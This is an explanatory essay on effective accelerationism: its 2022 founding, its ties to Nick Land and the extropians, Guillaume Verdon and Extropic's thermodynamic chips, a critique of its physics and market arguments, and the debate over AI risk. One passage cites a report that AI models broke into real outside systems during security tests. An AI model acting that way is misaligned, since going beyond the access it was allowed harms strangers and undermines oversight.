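# Effective accelerationism (e/acc): its ideas, its people and its influence on AI policy

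## What is effective accelerationism, and who started it?

Effective accelerationism, or e/acc ("ee-ack"), is a movement for the fastest possible technological progress, especially in artificial intelligence. A handful of pseudonymous Twitter users started it in May 2022. Its followers believe that free markets and open research will make humanity richer and eventually carry intelligence beyond Earth, and that governments should not try to slow or direct the process. They most want artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that matches or exceeds people at most intellectual tasks. They call people who want to slow technology "decels" and people who expect AI to end in catastrophe "doomers".

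E/acc has no organisation or membership. Guillaume Verdon, the physicist behind the account Beff Jezos (a play on Jeff Bezos, the founder of Amazon), described his role modestly in a December 2023 interview, the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Guillaume Verdon*. He said that he puts out tweets and blog posts, and that anyone who dislikes part of the doctrine can start a variant. The meaning of e/acc therefore depends on who is using the term. The founders' 2022 writings are often stranger than what investors later meant when they put "e/acc" next to their names.

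### The founding in 2022

Effective accelerationism grew out of conversations that began before it had a name. Two of its founders, Beff Jezos and Bayeslord, described them in early 2023 in a Twitter Space, a live audio room on the site. diyhpl.us' *twitter spaces bayeslord v. pmarca* (2023) is a rough transcript. Bayeslord remembered rooms of five, ten or perhaps twenty people at three or four in the morning. They talked about the meaning of life and where civilization was heading, and Beff said they bonded over mocking effective altruists and people who work on AI safety. In The New Atlantis' *Tech Strikes Back* (2024), the writer Nadia Asparouhova places the first of these sessions early in the Covid pandemic. She writes that many of the regulars worked at large technology companies, found their employers timid, and used pseudonyms so that venting would not hurt them at work.

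The name "effective accelerationism" appeared on Twitter on 31 May 2022. Know Your Meme's *e/acc (Effective Accelerationism)* reproduces the tweets. The user @creatine_cycle announced a new philosophy, invented "with the boys", and tagged @zestular, @BasedBeff and @bayeslord. @zestular, who also went by "swarthy", replied with the name and its abbreviation, e/acc. A day later, @BasedBeff defined e/acc as what happens when machine-learning engineers have had enough of technocrats who want to be the gatekeepers of AI.

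Swarthy also published a Substack post on 31 May, with ten numbered points. It begins with the claim that humanity's overarching goal is to preserve the light of consciousness. Swarthy argued that technology and markets, fused into one force called technocapital, are gaining power and can't be stopped. Whoever first controls that force will, in swarthy's view, have immense influence over the future of consciousness, so people should act now, while they still can. The tenth point defines e/acc as a set of ideas and practices for making a "technocapital singularity" more likely. Later versions tend to omit two statements from this first text. In one, swarthy conceded that advancing technology makes it easier to extinguish all conscious life in our corner of the universe, adding only that stalling has risks too. In the other, swarthy insisted, in capitals, that humans have agency over how the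 process turns out. That seems to conflict with the claim that the process is unstoppable, though the charitable reading is that people can influence its direction but can't stop it.

The longer founding text followed on 10 July, when Beff and Bayeslord published the argument from physics that gave the movement its intellectual pretensions. *Notes on e/acc principles and tenets* refers readers back to "the original post by Swarthy" and to the Twitter Spaces. Four people helped start the movement, although interviewers often introduce Verdon as its creator. One announced it, swarthy named it and wrote the first post, and Verdon and Bayeslord wrote the text that most readers now cite and then kept the movement going. By early 2023 swarthy had largely stopped tweeting.

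The founders kept e/acc vague partly on purpose. Bayeslord said that the group had no time to write 50,000-word rebuttals of its opponents, so it published bare principles and found that the lack of detail gave critics little to attack. Verdon similarly told Fridman that the jokes were camouflage, because it is hard to argue with a cartoon frog and stay dignified. This worked well as publicity, but it also means that some e/acc claims have no settled meaning, and a critic who takes one literally may hear that it was a joke.

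### What it took from Nick Land

Accelerationism is an older family of theories according to which capitalism and technology should be intensified rather than restrained. Its central figure is the British philosopher Nick Land, who taught at the University of Warwick in the 1990s. He described capitalism as a runaway process that was already a kind of artificial intelligence, with human beings as its temporary raw material. Left-wing accelerationists hoped to push the same process until it led to something better than capitalism. By the late 2010s, rival camps on Twitter called themselves left/acc, right/acc and u/acc (for "unconditional"), and e/acc copied the format.

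E/acc borrows openly from Land. Swarthy's post quotes his line that accelerationism is "simply the self-awareness of capitalism", and a footnote to the "Notes" credits him with the idea that capitalism is a form of intelligence. But e/acc dropped his verdict on capitalism. In the Twitter Space, the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen tried to summarise Land's view and described a machine with its own goals that has enslaved mankind. Amjad Masad, who runs the software company Replit, added that in this picture the machine might not work for humanity's benefit. Andreessen then said that the process is "actually good", and Masad replied that this was the "effective" part of effective accelerationism.

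That exchange shows how e/acc keeps Land's description of the market but reverses his judgement of it. Nobody in the exchange explained why a machine with its own goals would share ours. Readers who came to accelerationism through Land and his left-wing successors find little substance in the result. Xenogothic's *Effective Accelerationism* (2023), a post by a longtime writer on the subject, dismisses it as rebranded neoliberal market optimism. The charge fits Andreessen, who told the founders that he wanted more growth and more technology because stagnation had been the real problem since the 1970s. It fits Verdon less well, because he wrote that intelligence will have to leave biology behind to reach the stars, which is much closer to Land's thinking than to market optimism.

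### Extropians, transhumanists and the TESCREAL label

E/acc also resembles the extropian movement, a Californian subculture of the 1990s. The extropians were the most exuberant and libertarian wing of transhumanism, which aims to use technology to overcome the limits of the human body and mind. They took their name from "extropy", a word coined as the opposite of entropy, meaning growing order, intelligence and vitality. They used a mailing list to debate life extension, nanotechnology, digital money and settling space. Giulio Prisco, who has called himself an extropian ever since, wrote in Turing Church's *Effective accelerationism (e/acc) is good* (2023) that e/acc gave him "similar vibes" and was really about everything the old list used to discuss.

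E/acc shares with the extropians a belief that optimism is a duty, a desire to expand into space and a dislike of regulation. Many extropians hoped to live indefinitely, but Verdon told Fridman that he is "for death", because companies, empires and people that never die stop the larger system from adapting, though he would like lives to be longer. According to the "Notes", e/acc also differs from transhumanism in having no special loyalty to biological life. This overstates the difference, since Prisco lists uploading minds to computers among the extropians' regular topics. It is harder to show that e/acc descends directly from extropianism than that the two are similar. The "Notes" cite Land and the physicist Jeremy England but no extropian, and the best hint of extropian influence is the name that Verdon gave his company, Extropic.

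Timnit Gebru, an AI researcher, and Émile Torres, a philosopher, make a stronger claim about this ancestry. They argue that seven ideologies form one bundle, with common roots, some of them in eugenics, and a common utopia of superintelligent machines and space colonies. They coined the acronym TESCREAL for the seven: transhumanism, extropianism, singularitarianism (the expectation of a sudden leap to superhuman AI), cosmism (the dream of spreading through the cosmos), rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism (the view that the far future should weigh heavily in what we do now). Torres argued in December 2023 that e/acc extends the bundle.

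Many of the people given this label reject it as guilt by association, and Gebru is not a neutral observer. Asparouhova quotes her calling e/acc's adherents "absolutely bonkers" when the movement appeared. Even so, Prisco, who is friendly to e/acc, supports part of the genealogy. He describes extropy, futurism and cosmism as closely related and e/acc as a new instance of the same spirit. But the label also covers effective altruism, which e/acc set out to mock. Torres replies that the two movements share a goal but disagree about how dangerous it is to get there. Torres may be right about the shared goal, but for anyone deciding whether to regulate AI, the dispute is entirely about the danger, and the label groups together people who disagree about it.

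### The quarrel with effective altruism, and FTX

Effective altruism (EA) is a movement that uses evidence and reasoning to do the most good. Its members fund malaria nets, campaigns for farm animals, and research on reducing risks from AI, including the risk that it kills everyone. The name "effective accelerationism" is a play on "effective altruism". Beff recalled that EA was popular and "we decided to troll them a bit".

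Behind the joke lay two complaints. One is about what to maximise. Verdon told Fridman that EA counts pleasure and suffering, a measure he thinks people can cheat: they could scroll TikTok forever and feel fine while civilization decays. He would rather measure progress in energy, which is physical and hard to fake. (Plenty of effective altruists do not think pleasure is the only thing that matters, so this hits some of them and misses others.)

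The other complaint is about power. Bayeslord traced e/acc partly to a 2019 paper by the Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom, "The Vulnerable World Hypothesis". Bostrom argued that if some future invention lets almost anyone destroy civilization, only extensive surveillance and effective global governance could prevent them from doing so. His argument was conditional, but Bayeslord read it as recommending a global panopticon. Bayeslord was alarmed that such ideas were circulating just as Sam Bankman-Fried, the cryptocurrency billionaire and EA's most famous donor, was gaining political influence.

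If Bayeslord remembers correctly, Bankman-Fried's rise provoked the founders of e/acc. The collapse of his exchange, FTX, cannot explain the founding, because FTX went bankrupt in November 2022, more than five months after the first e/acc posts. A common story nonetheless holds that his disgrace discredited EA and cleared the way for its rival.

The timing of FTX's collapse means it could have helped e/acc to spread. The e/acc tweets from June to October 2022 that Know Your Meme collected drew around 200 likes each, while three from January to March 2023 drew between about 1,100 and 4,200. But these are hand-picked examples, and the most popular came from the musician Grimes, who already had a large audience. OpenAI also released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, less than three weeks after FTX filed for bankruptcy, and public interest in AI surged. A before-and-after comparison can't separate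 the effects of the two events.

Writers on the movement disagree about how much the collapse of FTX contributed to e/acc's rise. Mother Jones presents e/acc as a repudiation of EA, which Bankman-Fried had backed. Molly White, in Citation Needed's *Effective obfuscation*, writes that Bankman-Fried made EA known to outsiders, but that e/acc reached the mainstream only later, during the OpenAI crisis of November 2023. In that crisis, a board that included people with EA ties dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, and took him back within days. Asparouhova attributes e/acc's appeal to the backlash against technology companies after 2016 and the sudden prominence of AI safety, and FTX plays no part in her account. When Fridman asked Verdon what had gone wrong with EA, Verdon talked about its hold over AI companies and the OpenAI board and did not mention FTX. The collapse probably made a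 joke at EA's expense more effective, but the evidence that it did much more is weak. There is a better case that ChatGPT and the OpenAI crisis contributed to e/acc's rise.

### Verdon, Bayeslord and the Forbes article

Verdon is a French Canadian from Montreal. He trained in theoretical physics, worked on black holes, and then moved into quantum machine learning, which tries to run learning algorithms on quantum computers. At the University of Waterloo in Ontario, he helped start TensorFlow Quantum, software that combines quantum programs with ordinary neural networks. He went on to work for Google and for X, the secretive laboratory of Google's parent company. Over about eight years he lost patience with quantum computing, saying its timelines had begun to look like those of nuclear fusion. He quit, sold his car, moved back in with his parents and bought about $100,000 worth of graphics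 processors, the chips that run most AI. He founded Extropic in 2022, around the time he was writing the "Notes".

Much less is known about Bayeslord, who wrote the "Notes" with Verdon and took part in the early Spaces. Verdon told Fridman that Bayeslord was a different person and still anonymous, "luckily and hopefully forever".

On 1 December 2023, Forbes published an article by Emily Baker-White that identified Verdon as Beff Jezos. Verdon says the reporters went through company filings with the US Securities and Exchange Commission and his private Facebook account, and contacted his investors. They also compared recordings of his public talks with Beff's voice on Twitter Spaces, and the National Center for Media Forensics at the University of Colorado Denver found a match. Verdon then confirmed that he was Beff, and says the reporters had him cornered.

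Forbes defended the decision by saying that his identity was a matter of public interest. Verdon called it doxxing, the exposure of private information against someone's will, and said that critics of powerful companies need pseudonyms so that nobody knows where to apply pressure. Mike Solana defended him in Pirate Wires (2023), asking why a magazine would unmask a man with so little influence, an early-stage founder with 50,000 followers. But Verdon weakened that defence when he told Fridman that executives at AI companies "really cared" what his community thought of their moves. A man who shapes opinion on AI regulation while running an AI hardware company has a stake that his readers might want to know about, and they had no way to know about it before December 2023. That is a fair case for naming him, but it does not resolve his general worry about what happens to anonymous critics once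 they become popular.

### Extropic

Extropic builds what Verdon calls thermodynamic computers. An ordinary chip uses energy to hold every bit at 0 or 1, because a stray flip is an error. But much of generative AI consists of random sampling. A model calculates how likely each possible next word or image is, then picks one at random according to those probabilities. A conventional computer does a lot of exact arithmetic and then simulates the random choice, whereas Extropic wants the circuit itself to make that choice at random.

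Its basic component is the probabilistic bit, or p-bit, which UC Santa Barbara's *Programmable Probabilistic Computer with 1,000,000 p-bits*, a page about an academic project separate from Extropic, describes as a circuit that fluctuates between 0 and 1. Natural electrical noise can drive the fluctuation, as Communications of the ACM explains, and engineers can bias it. In the standard model, the chance that p-bit *i* reads 1 is

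P(sᵢ = 1) = 1 / (1 + e^−(bᵢ + Σⱼ wᵢⱼsⱼ)),

where bᵢ is the bit's own bias, sⱼ is the current state of each neighbour and wᵢⱼ is the strength of the connection between them. With no bias and no input the bit is a fair coin. A strong positive input pins it near 1, a strong negative one near 0. When many connected p-bits keep updating, the network wanders through patterns and visits some more often than others. Training sets the connections so that the frequent patterns look like the data, and reading the chip at some moment then yields a sample.

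Extropic unveiled its first hardware in October 2025. Its *Thermodynamic Computing From Zero to One* (2025) promised generative AI for "radically less energy" than deep learning on GPUs. Extropic described the prototype chip, X0, as a first step toward production. In the summer of 2026, Extropic (2026) announced a larger chip, Z1, along with programming software called Torx and a plan for clusters of a billion p-bits.

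On 4 September, Extropic's *Z1T* (2026) introduced a family of models that resemble transformers, the architecture behind today's chatbots, and advertised over 100 times the energy efficiency of GPUs. That figure comes from modelling, and Extropic calls its energy and latency numbers estimates and the whole study preliminary. The estimates assume that Z1 chips work alongside FPGAs, conventional chips that engineers can rewire after manufacture, which handle the operations Z1 cannot. The comparison is only with Nvidia's H100, a GPU from 2022 that newer ones have overtaken. The models are also unusual, with weights of only four bits and four incoming connections per output, because Z1's wiring is sparse. An energy comparison is most meaningful when both machines produce work of equal quality. Extropic has published its training recipe and one model's weights, which outsiders can use to check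 that model's quality but not the energy figure.

Z1T is also less elegant than the original design. Transformer layers pass definite numbers to one another, so Extropic averages readings from the p-bits instead of using single samples. Halving the random error takes four times as many independent readings, because the error shrinks only with the square root of their number. The estimate may still prove right, but showing that will require a measurement on working hardware, compared with a current GPU and a conventional model of the same quality.

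On 30 July 2026 Extropic (2026) announced a $75 million letter of intent with the US Department of Commerce to expand its technology and bring production to the United States. A letter of intent normally states what the parties plan and leaves the binding terms to a later agreement. In 2023 Verdon had told Fridman that he wanted "separation of AI and state". Public money for a small challenger differs from the cartel of government and the biggest AI companies that he mainly feared then, but it still falls short of separation.

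Verdon has a commercial interest in what e/acc recommends. A company that sells AI hardware gains when people build more AI, and the rules he attacked in that interview included the idea of registering GPUs with the government. This is a good reason to check his factual claims, especially those about computing and energy, and to ask what he leaves out. It does not show that he is insincere or wrong, and someone who believed all this in 2022 might well have started just such a company. Verdon himself argues that big AI companies find talk of doom useful because it invites regulatory capture, the bending of regulation to serve the firms it is meant to restrain. If their interests are grounds for suspicion, so are his, but the arguments on both sides still need to be judged on their merits. A successful Z1 chip would not show that the laws of physics favour growing civilizations, since it could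 draw samples from noise whether or not they do.

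## Does the argument from physics and markets hold up?

The idea that physics favours growing civilizations comes from the "Notes on e/acc principles and tenets", which Beff and Bayeslord wrote as a loose string of bullet points. Put in order, the argument runs like this:

1. When an outside source of energy keeps driving matter, the matter tends to rearrange itself so that it captures more free energy (energy that can do useful work) and turns it into entropy. The physicist Jeremy England calls this dissipative adaptation. Beff and Bayeslord conclude that the universe "exponentially favors" futures in which matter does it better.
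2. Life is a case of this, because organisms that copy themselves burn through more free energy. Intelligence helps them find more of it. Companies and states are "meta-organisms" that do the same on a larger scale.
3. Capitalism moves resources to the meta-organisms that are most useful to civilization, so it is itself a form of intelligence.
4. Central control of this system fails, because planners lack the information they would need and because they suppress the variety on which adaptation depends.
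5. People should therefore follow the "will of the universe" towards larger and smarter civilizations that use more energy.

### The thermodynamic god and the Kardashev scale

E/acc half-jokingly calls this physical tendency the thermodynamic god. Verdon said on the Lex Fridman Podcast that the group talks about thermodynamics "being our god", but he was serious about the underlying claim. When Fridman asked about the meaning of it all, Verdon answered that thermodynamics is why life and civilization exist.

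The practical goal is to climb the Kardashev scale, which ranks civilizations by the energy they use. In Verdon's version, a Type I civilization uses as much power as the sunlight reaching Earth, Type II uses the whole output of the Sun, and Type III that of a galaxy. Humanity now uses roughly 20 terawatts and the Earth intercepts about 170,000 terawatts of sunlight, so even Type I would require more than eight thousand times as much power as we use today. Reactors on the ground could not supply that much, because their waste heat would make the planet unlivable, so the goal only makes sense together with e/acc's other ambition of leaving Earth.

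A Substack post that Fridman read to Verdon names nuclear fission as the near-term way to get more energy. It also calls for population growth, economic growth, AGI and interstellar transport. Verdon blamed green movements for closing Germany's reactors and making the country dependent on Russian fuel. There is a good case for nuclear power and cheap energy, based on costs, safety, emissions and what people could do with the electricity. Someone can accept that case without believing in a thermodynamic god. Even if a law of nature favoured energy use, a government could not use it to decide whether to build reactors or solar panels.

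### The Crooks relation

Beff and Bayeslord derive dissipative adaptation from the "Jarzynski-Crooks fluctuation dissipation theorem". That name combines separate results, as the history in *What is a Fluctuation Theorem?* (Cuneo, Jakšić and colleagues, 2026) shows. A fluctuation-dissipation relation links the random jiggling of a system to the friction it meets. Einstein's formula for a particle drifting in a fluid is an early example. In 1997 Christopher Jarzynski showed how to calculate a difference in free energy by averaging over many runs of a process that may be far from equilibrium. Gavin Crooks then found a more detailed relation, from which Jarzynski's follows. The confused name matters less than the fact that none of these results ranks possible futures.

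Crooks (1999), in *Entropy production fluctuation theorem and the nonequilibrium work relation*, used the example of a gas in a cylinder whose walls keep it in contact with surroundings at a constant temperature. Push the piston in at a steady speed and measure the work, W, that this takes. The answer varies a little from run to run, because the molecules start in different positions. Now do the reverse: start with the compressed gas at rest and pull the piston out at the same speed. The two sets of measurements obey

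P_F(W) / P_R(−W) = exp[(W − ΔF)/kT].

Here P_F(W) is the probability that the compression takes work W, and P_R(−W) is the probability that the expansion gives the same amount back. ΔF is the change in the gas's free energy, which is the work an infinitely slow compression would need. W − ΔF is therefore the work wasted as heat. T is the temperature, and k is Boltzmann's constant, which converts temperature into energy.

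Suppose the wasted work is 5kT. The ratio is then e⁵, or about 148, so a compression that takes work W is about 148 times as likely as an expansion that returns all of it. At room temperature, 5kT is about 2 × 10⁻²⁰ joules. For anything large enough to see, the waste is far greater, so the reverse never happens in practice.

Both probabilities concern the same process, run forwards and backwards. But Beff and Bayeslord need odds on two different futures that start from the same present, such as a huge civilization and a modest one. The figure of 148 does not measure how likely anyone is to compress the gas rather than heat it.

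### Why dissipation is not enough

England and two colleagues did try to compare rival outcomes. Perunov, Marsland and England (2014), in *Statistical Physics of Adaptation*, considered a collection of particles that sits in a heat bath while an outside force drives it. It starts in state I and might end in state II or state III. With some simplifying assumptions, they reached

ln[P(I→II) / P(I→III)] = Δ ln Ω + Δ ln R + ΔΨ − ΔΦ,

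where each Δ means the value for II minus the value for III. Ω measures how many microscopic arrangements belong to an outcome, so disordered outcomes have an advantage. Ψ is the average heat given off on the way there, in units of kT, and Φ corrects for how much that heat varies between runs. R is the probability that the system would return to I if someone reversed every particle's motion and ran the outside force backwards.

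An outcome is likelier when it is easier to undo because R measures kinetic accessibility, meaning how easily the system can move between two states. A high energy barrier slows movement in both directions, so a state that is hard to get back from is usually hard to reach.

If II gives off 5kT more heat than III and everything else is equal, II is 148 times as likely, which is the kind of exponential preference that e/acc proponents want. But if II also lies behind a barrier that makes its return probability a thousand times smaller, the ratio falls to 0.148. III is then nearly seven times as likely as II, even though it gives off less heat.

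Perunov and colleagues illustrate the effect of dissipation with a particle that can hop left or right over equal barriers. They make the left-hand barrier and the energy of the left-hand state rise and fall together. The particle is then more likely to hop left, and it gives off extra heat when it does. Likelihood and dissipation match in this example because they designed it to hold the return probability fixed. They also point out that a driven system can produce plenty of heat by cycling through the same states.

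The theory still gave the founders some basis for their argument. Perunov and colleagues argue that ordered, stable structures that form far from equilibrium must have reliably absorbed and dissipated work as they formed, and that driven matter should tend towards such structures. But they call their extension of this idea from simple models to complex matter a plausibility argument. Marsh (2022), in *Thermodynamics and the Origin of Life*, calls the link between dissipative adaptation and real physical systems "still somewhat controversial". He repeats a referee's objection that absorbing work makes a path more likely than its own reversal, but not necessarily more likely than a completely different path.

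Past dissipation does not guarantee further dissipation. Marsh describes a simulated chemical mixture, studied by England and others, that settled into states less able to absorb work than its earlier ones. England made the same point in a 2015 paper quoted in the comments on *The predictive power of dissipative adaptation*, a LessWrong essay about e/acc's physics. He wrote that a vibrating goblet can absorb energy until it breaks, and that the most likely outcome is then "a pile of broken shards".

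The essay *The predictive power of dissipative adaptation* applies England's theory to systems larger than a test tube. Sunlight that misses a tree still warms the soil, so a patch of ground with a tree produces about as much entropy as one without. Mercury receives roughly the same total sunlight as Earth, because it is smaller but much closer to the Sun, and it turns that sunlight into heat without any life. The universe as a whole has no known outside source of energy, so England's assumptions do not cover it. Most of the entropy inside the observable universe belongs to black holes. In the comments, the essay's author estimated that if a galactic civilization stopped two black holes, each three times the mass of the Sun, from merging, it would need over 3 trillion years to make up the lost entropy.

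A commenter objected that these cases are hand-picked, and that life might increase dissipation if the boundaries were drawn elsewhere. For example, a patch of air above the ground lets most sunlight through, so anything that absorbed light there would increase dissipation. This is a fair defence of the theory as an account of some local systems. But if the answer depends on where one draws the boundary, the theory can't support a forecast about civilization in general. *The Planetary Cost of AI Acceleration* (2026) still takes the stronger reading. It calls the scaling of systems an "innate" physical imperative and rejects slowing down on that basis, which goes well beyond what Perunov and colleagues derived.

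### Capitalism, variety and central control

Whether capitalism is intelligent depends on the definition of intelligence. Verdon told Fridman that intelligence is the ability to perceive, predict and control the world. By that standard, a market, including its traders and companies, could reasonably be called intelligent. That would not make its results good for people, as Nick Land's darker version of the idea suggested. Markets respond to what people can pay for, which is not always what they most need.

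To defend competition, Beff and Bayeslord cite the geneticist Ronald Fisher's fundamental theorem of natural selection. In their version, average fitness rises at a rate proportional to the variance in fitness. Fisher meant only the part of the variance that comes from inherited genes. If two groups of equal size leave an average of 1.0 and 1.2 offspring per member, and offspring resemble their parents exactly, mean fitness is 1.10 and the variance is 0.01. In the next generation, the fitter group makes up 54.5% of the population and mean fitness is about 1.109. The increase of 0.009 is the variance divided by the original mean.

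Fitness in this calculation measures only the number of offspring, not whether anyone is healthy, free or happy. Bacteria that resist antibiotics are fitter in a hospital than bacteria that don't, but their resistance makes patients' infections harder to treat. For companies, the nearest equivalent of fitness is growth, and a cigarette maker can grow faster than a greengrocer even though its products harm its customers.

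Greater variance also has a downside. If the two groups had fitnesses of 0.2 and 2.0, the mean would again start at 1.10, but it would rise to about 1.84 in one generation because the weaker group would shrink from half the population to an eleventh. Selection also reduces variety as the winners take over, so an economy needs a steady supply of new ideas. That is a good reason to let people experiment, but we can see this without Fisher's theorem.

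Friedrich Hayek made a better argument for markets, without thermodynamics, in his 1945 essay "The Use of Knowledge in Society". He wrote that useful knowledge is scattered among millions of people who each know their own circumstances, and that no planner can collect it all in time. Prices solve part of the problem. When tin becomes scarce, its price rises, and people use less of it without having to know why.

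Beff and Bayeslord similarly complain that planners see only part of the system. They add that even a government that watched everything would fail, because it would rely on models simple enough for people to understand. They also say that corruption at the top of a hierarchy spreads throughout it. Verdon gave the example of a company in which all 10,000 employees report directly to the chief executive. He thought even an AI would struggle in that job, which is why companies have layers of managers who each handle part of the work.

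These arguments are strong against planning a whole economy but much weaker against particular rules. A government can ban lead in petrol without knowing how to run a refinery. And if society is too chaotic for regulators to predict the effects of a rule, e/acc's supporters can't be confident about the effects of having none either.

Market failures also limit Hayek's argument. A price reflects what matters to the buyer and the seller, but it can leave out harm to everyone else. If a factory's smoke makes its neighbours ill, its products will be too cheap and it will make too many of them. When Fridman objected that markets suffer from manipulation and poor information, Verdon answered that this is why people need free speech and free information. That helps misled customers, but it does little for the neighbours, who may already know about the smoke. Verdon also accepts that companies should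 be liable for what their AI systems do. Liability can add the cost of the harm to the price, but courts have to enforce it, and no company can pay for damage that exceeds everything it owns.

*The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (2026) criticizes e/acc for its "blind faith in markets" and for wanting to manage modern technology with an 18th-century economic system. The system's age is a poor reason to reject it. A better reason is that market prices leave out some harms, a problem that Hayek's argument does not solve.

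### From "is" to "ought"

Even if physics did favour civilizations that use more energy, it would not follow that people should help them. The philosopher David Hume pointed out in the 18th century that claims about what is don't, by themselves, imply what ought to be. The argument in the "Notes" depends on the extra premise that whatever the universe favours is good. A commenter on Beff's post imagined a doctor who declines to treat a woman's cancer because the will of the universe is for her nutrients to return to the soil. The LessWrong essay gives the example of infant death, which was common in nature and which people rightly fought.

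Verdon replies that resistance is futile. He told Fridman that people can choose whether to believe in gravity but not whether to obey it, and in the same interview he said that the options are "to grow or die". But he also said that the thermodynamic tendency is statistical and doesn't put us on "stiff rails", and that believing in a better future makes it more likely. If growth were as inevitable as gravity, it wouldn't need a movement to promote it. If people can speed growth up or slow it down, they have a choice, and saying that resistance is futile doesn't help them make it.

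A more modest version of the argument survives this objection. A country that turns down a useful technology may lose wealth and power to a rival that adopts it, so holding back alone can be self-defeating. That is sometimes true, but it is a claim about rivalry, and agreements between rivals can change the outcome. It also doesn't show that the winners will be admirable, because competition can reward a ruthless government as well as a decent one.

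The chemist Wilhelm Ostwald drew nearly the opposite moral from similar physics. *The Beginning and the End* (2013) quotes his "thermodynamic imperative" of 1912: "Waste not free energy; treasure it and make the best use of it." Beff and Bayeslord are less clear about what they want. Early in the "Notes", the universe favours matter that turns free energy into entropy, but by the end the aim is to turn free energy into "utility". Doing more of the first need not produce more of the second. A draughty house, for example, uses more energy than a well-insulated one and is no more comfortable. This also weakens Verdon's claim that energy is a measure of progress that is hard to game, since wasting energy is the easiest way to raise the figure.

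### Would it matter if AI replaced people?

If growth and intelligence are what count, the future may not need human beings. Beff and Bayeslord say they have no "particular allegiance" to biological life, and they compare attachment to the human form to the old belief that the Sun goes round the Earth. They also argue that we would not exist if every ancestral species had feared its evolutionary offshoots. That is true, but it does not show that our arrival was good for any species we displaced.

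They do want the successors to be conscious. They suggest that consciousness appears once intelligence passes some threshold of scale and complexity, and they dismiss worries about "zombies", intelligent machines with no inner experience, because such machines would lose out to conscious ones. The "Notes" give no evidence for either claim. Evolution may have made use of consciousness in animals, but a machine might do the same work without it, and if consciousness uses energy, competition could remove it. The equations that Crooks and England derived contain no term for experience. This is a serious gap, because machines that feel nothing could fill a galaxy and would still rank very high on the Kardashev scale, which measures energy use.

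Verdon sounded friendlier to humans in his interview with Fridman. He thought people would most likely augment themselves with AI and live alongside AI that has no biological basis. He spoke of a duty to the future humans a larger civilization could support. Fridman raised AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks's argument that natural selection will favour AIs over humans and could lead to our extinction. Verdon replied that the market already selects for AIs that are useful to people, much as people bred wolves into dogs. He also said it wasn't clear to him that AI alone would beat humans and AI together.

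The comparison with dogs works only while people do the selecting, as they did when they controlled the food and decided which animals bred. If AIs ran companies and traded mainly with one another, usefulness to humans would no longer decide which of them spread. Verdon's answer describes the market of 2023 accurately, but Hendrycks asked what happens after AI no longer depends on people.

Language Log's *Effective X* (2023) reproduces a Business Insider headline according to which e/acc supporters don't care if AI replaces humans, as long as they make money. It also quotes Emmett Shear, briefly the interim chief executive of OpenAI, who said that EA and e/acc are mostly the same people and differ only on whether "humanity getting wiped out is a problem". Shear's joke is a good one but unfair, because accepting that other kinds of minds may one day succeed us is different from wanting humans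 gone. A parent can hope that their children will outlive them without wishing to die sooner. The "Notes" express this kind of acceptance, and Verdon plainly hopes that people will share in the future he describes.

But his principle gives that hope little support. He also told Fridman that civilization will converge on whatever arrangement of matter or information grows fastest. If that arrangement had no people in it, he would need a reason other than growth to object.

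## What does e/acc say about AI risk, and how do its critics answer?

Most people who call themselves e/acc do not want machines to replace humanity. In *Based Beff Jezos and the Accelerationists* (2023), Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, mentions surveys in which perhaps 15% of people with "e/acc" in their Twitter profiles accepted human extinction. The others mostly disagree with AI safety researchers about facts, such as how likely a catastrophe is and whether rules would prevent one.

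Two public statements in 2023 made this a political dispute. On 22 March the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on risks from technology, published an open letter asking laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than OpenAI's GPT-4 for at least six months, and governments to impose a pause if the laboratories refused. Elon Musk and Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, signed it. On 30 May the Center for AI Safety published a one-sentence statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. Bengio signed this too, as did Geoffrey Hinton, another pioneer of deep learning, and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic.

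### Speculation, delay and lives

Marc Andreessen replied in June 2023 with the essay "Why AI Will Save the World". He wrote that AI has no evolved drive to survive and won't come alive any more than a toaster will. He also asked what testable hypothesis people worried about AI had, and what would prove them wrong. In a manifesto that October, he called deaths that AI could have prevented "a form of murder".

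Nobody can test human extinction in advance, so anyone who insists on direct evidence will get it too late. But people can test some of the steps towards a disaster. Anthropic reported in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) that its models had broken into real outside systems during security tests. These break-ins were far less serious than extinction, but they show that software can harm strangers without being alive.

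Rough numbers help in assessing the claim about lives. About 30 million people die every six months, out of a world population of 8.2 billion. Suppose, very generously, that AI would have saved them all. Even ignoring future generations, a six-month pause would still save as many lives on average as it lost if it cut the chance of everyone dying by a little under 0.4 percentage points. By this measure, someone who puts the risk at one in a million should reject the pause, while someone who puts it at 10% should accept it if the extra time would remove a twenty-fifth of the danger. It is far from clear that six months would have done that. Eliezer Yudkowsky, the best-known proponent of the view that AI is likely to kill everyone, refused to sign the letter because he thought it asked for too little.

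Verdon objects to caution more generally. In July 2026, on *Beff Jezos and Effective Accelerationism*, episode 115 of the physicist Steve Hsu's podcast Manifold, he compared doomers to people who keep their savings out of the stock market and never grow richer. Hsu suggested that doomers would welcome variety as long as someone prevented the worst outcomes. Verdon replied that this is impossible, because disruptive inventions also come from rare events. But people often guard against the worst outcomes without ending invention. For example, only two laboratories in the world are allowed to keep smallpox, and biologists still invent vaccines.

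The comparison with investing also fails when a loss can be total, because markets are good at correcting mistakes only when someone survives to correct them. Suppose a fund grows by 50% in a good year but has a 5% chance each year of losing everything for good. Its expected value rises by 42.5% a year (1.5 × 0.95 = 1.425), but its chance of surviving fifty years is about 8% (0.95⁵⁰). An investor can spread money over many such funds, but humanity can't spread its risk this way because there is only one humanity.

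Verdon also thinks that fear of doom brings it about. In a March 2023 Twitter conversation, transcribed in diyhpl.us' *grimes v. e/acc* (2023), he said that a "doomer mind virus" had made some people depressed or suicidal, and that this was one reason for starting e/acc. He calls doom "hyperstitious", a term from Nick Land's circle for beliefs that make themselves true. His one good example is that warnings about superhuman AI inspired some founders of the companies now building it. He told Manifold that laboratory leaders had treated the doomers' vision as a product idea. But it doesn't follow that disaster becomes less likely if people stop thinking about it, since engineers make bridges safer by studying how they collapse.

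### One AI or many

E/acc's supporters would rely on competition to protect people. Verdon told Manifold that the greatest danger is "a huge gap in capabilities", because whoever has much better AI could predict and control everyone else. On this view, if many people and companies have AI of similar strength, none can dominate.

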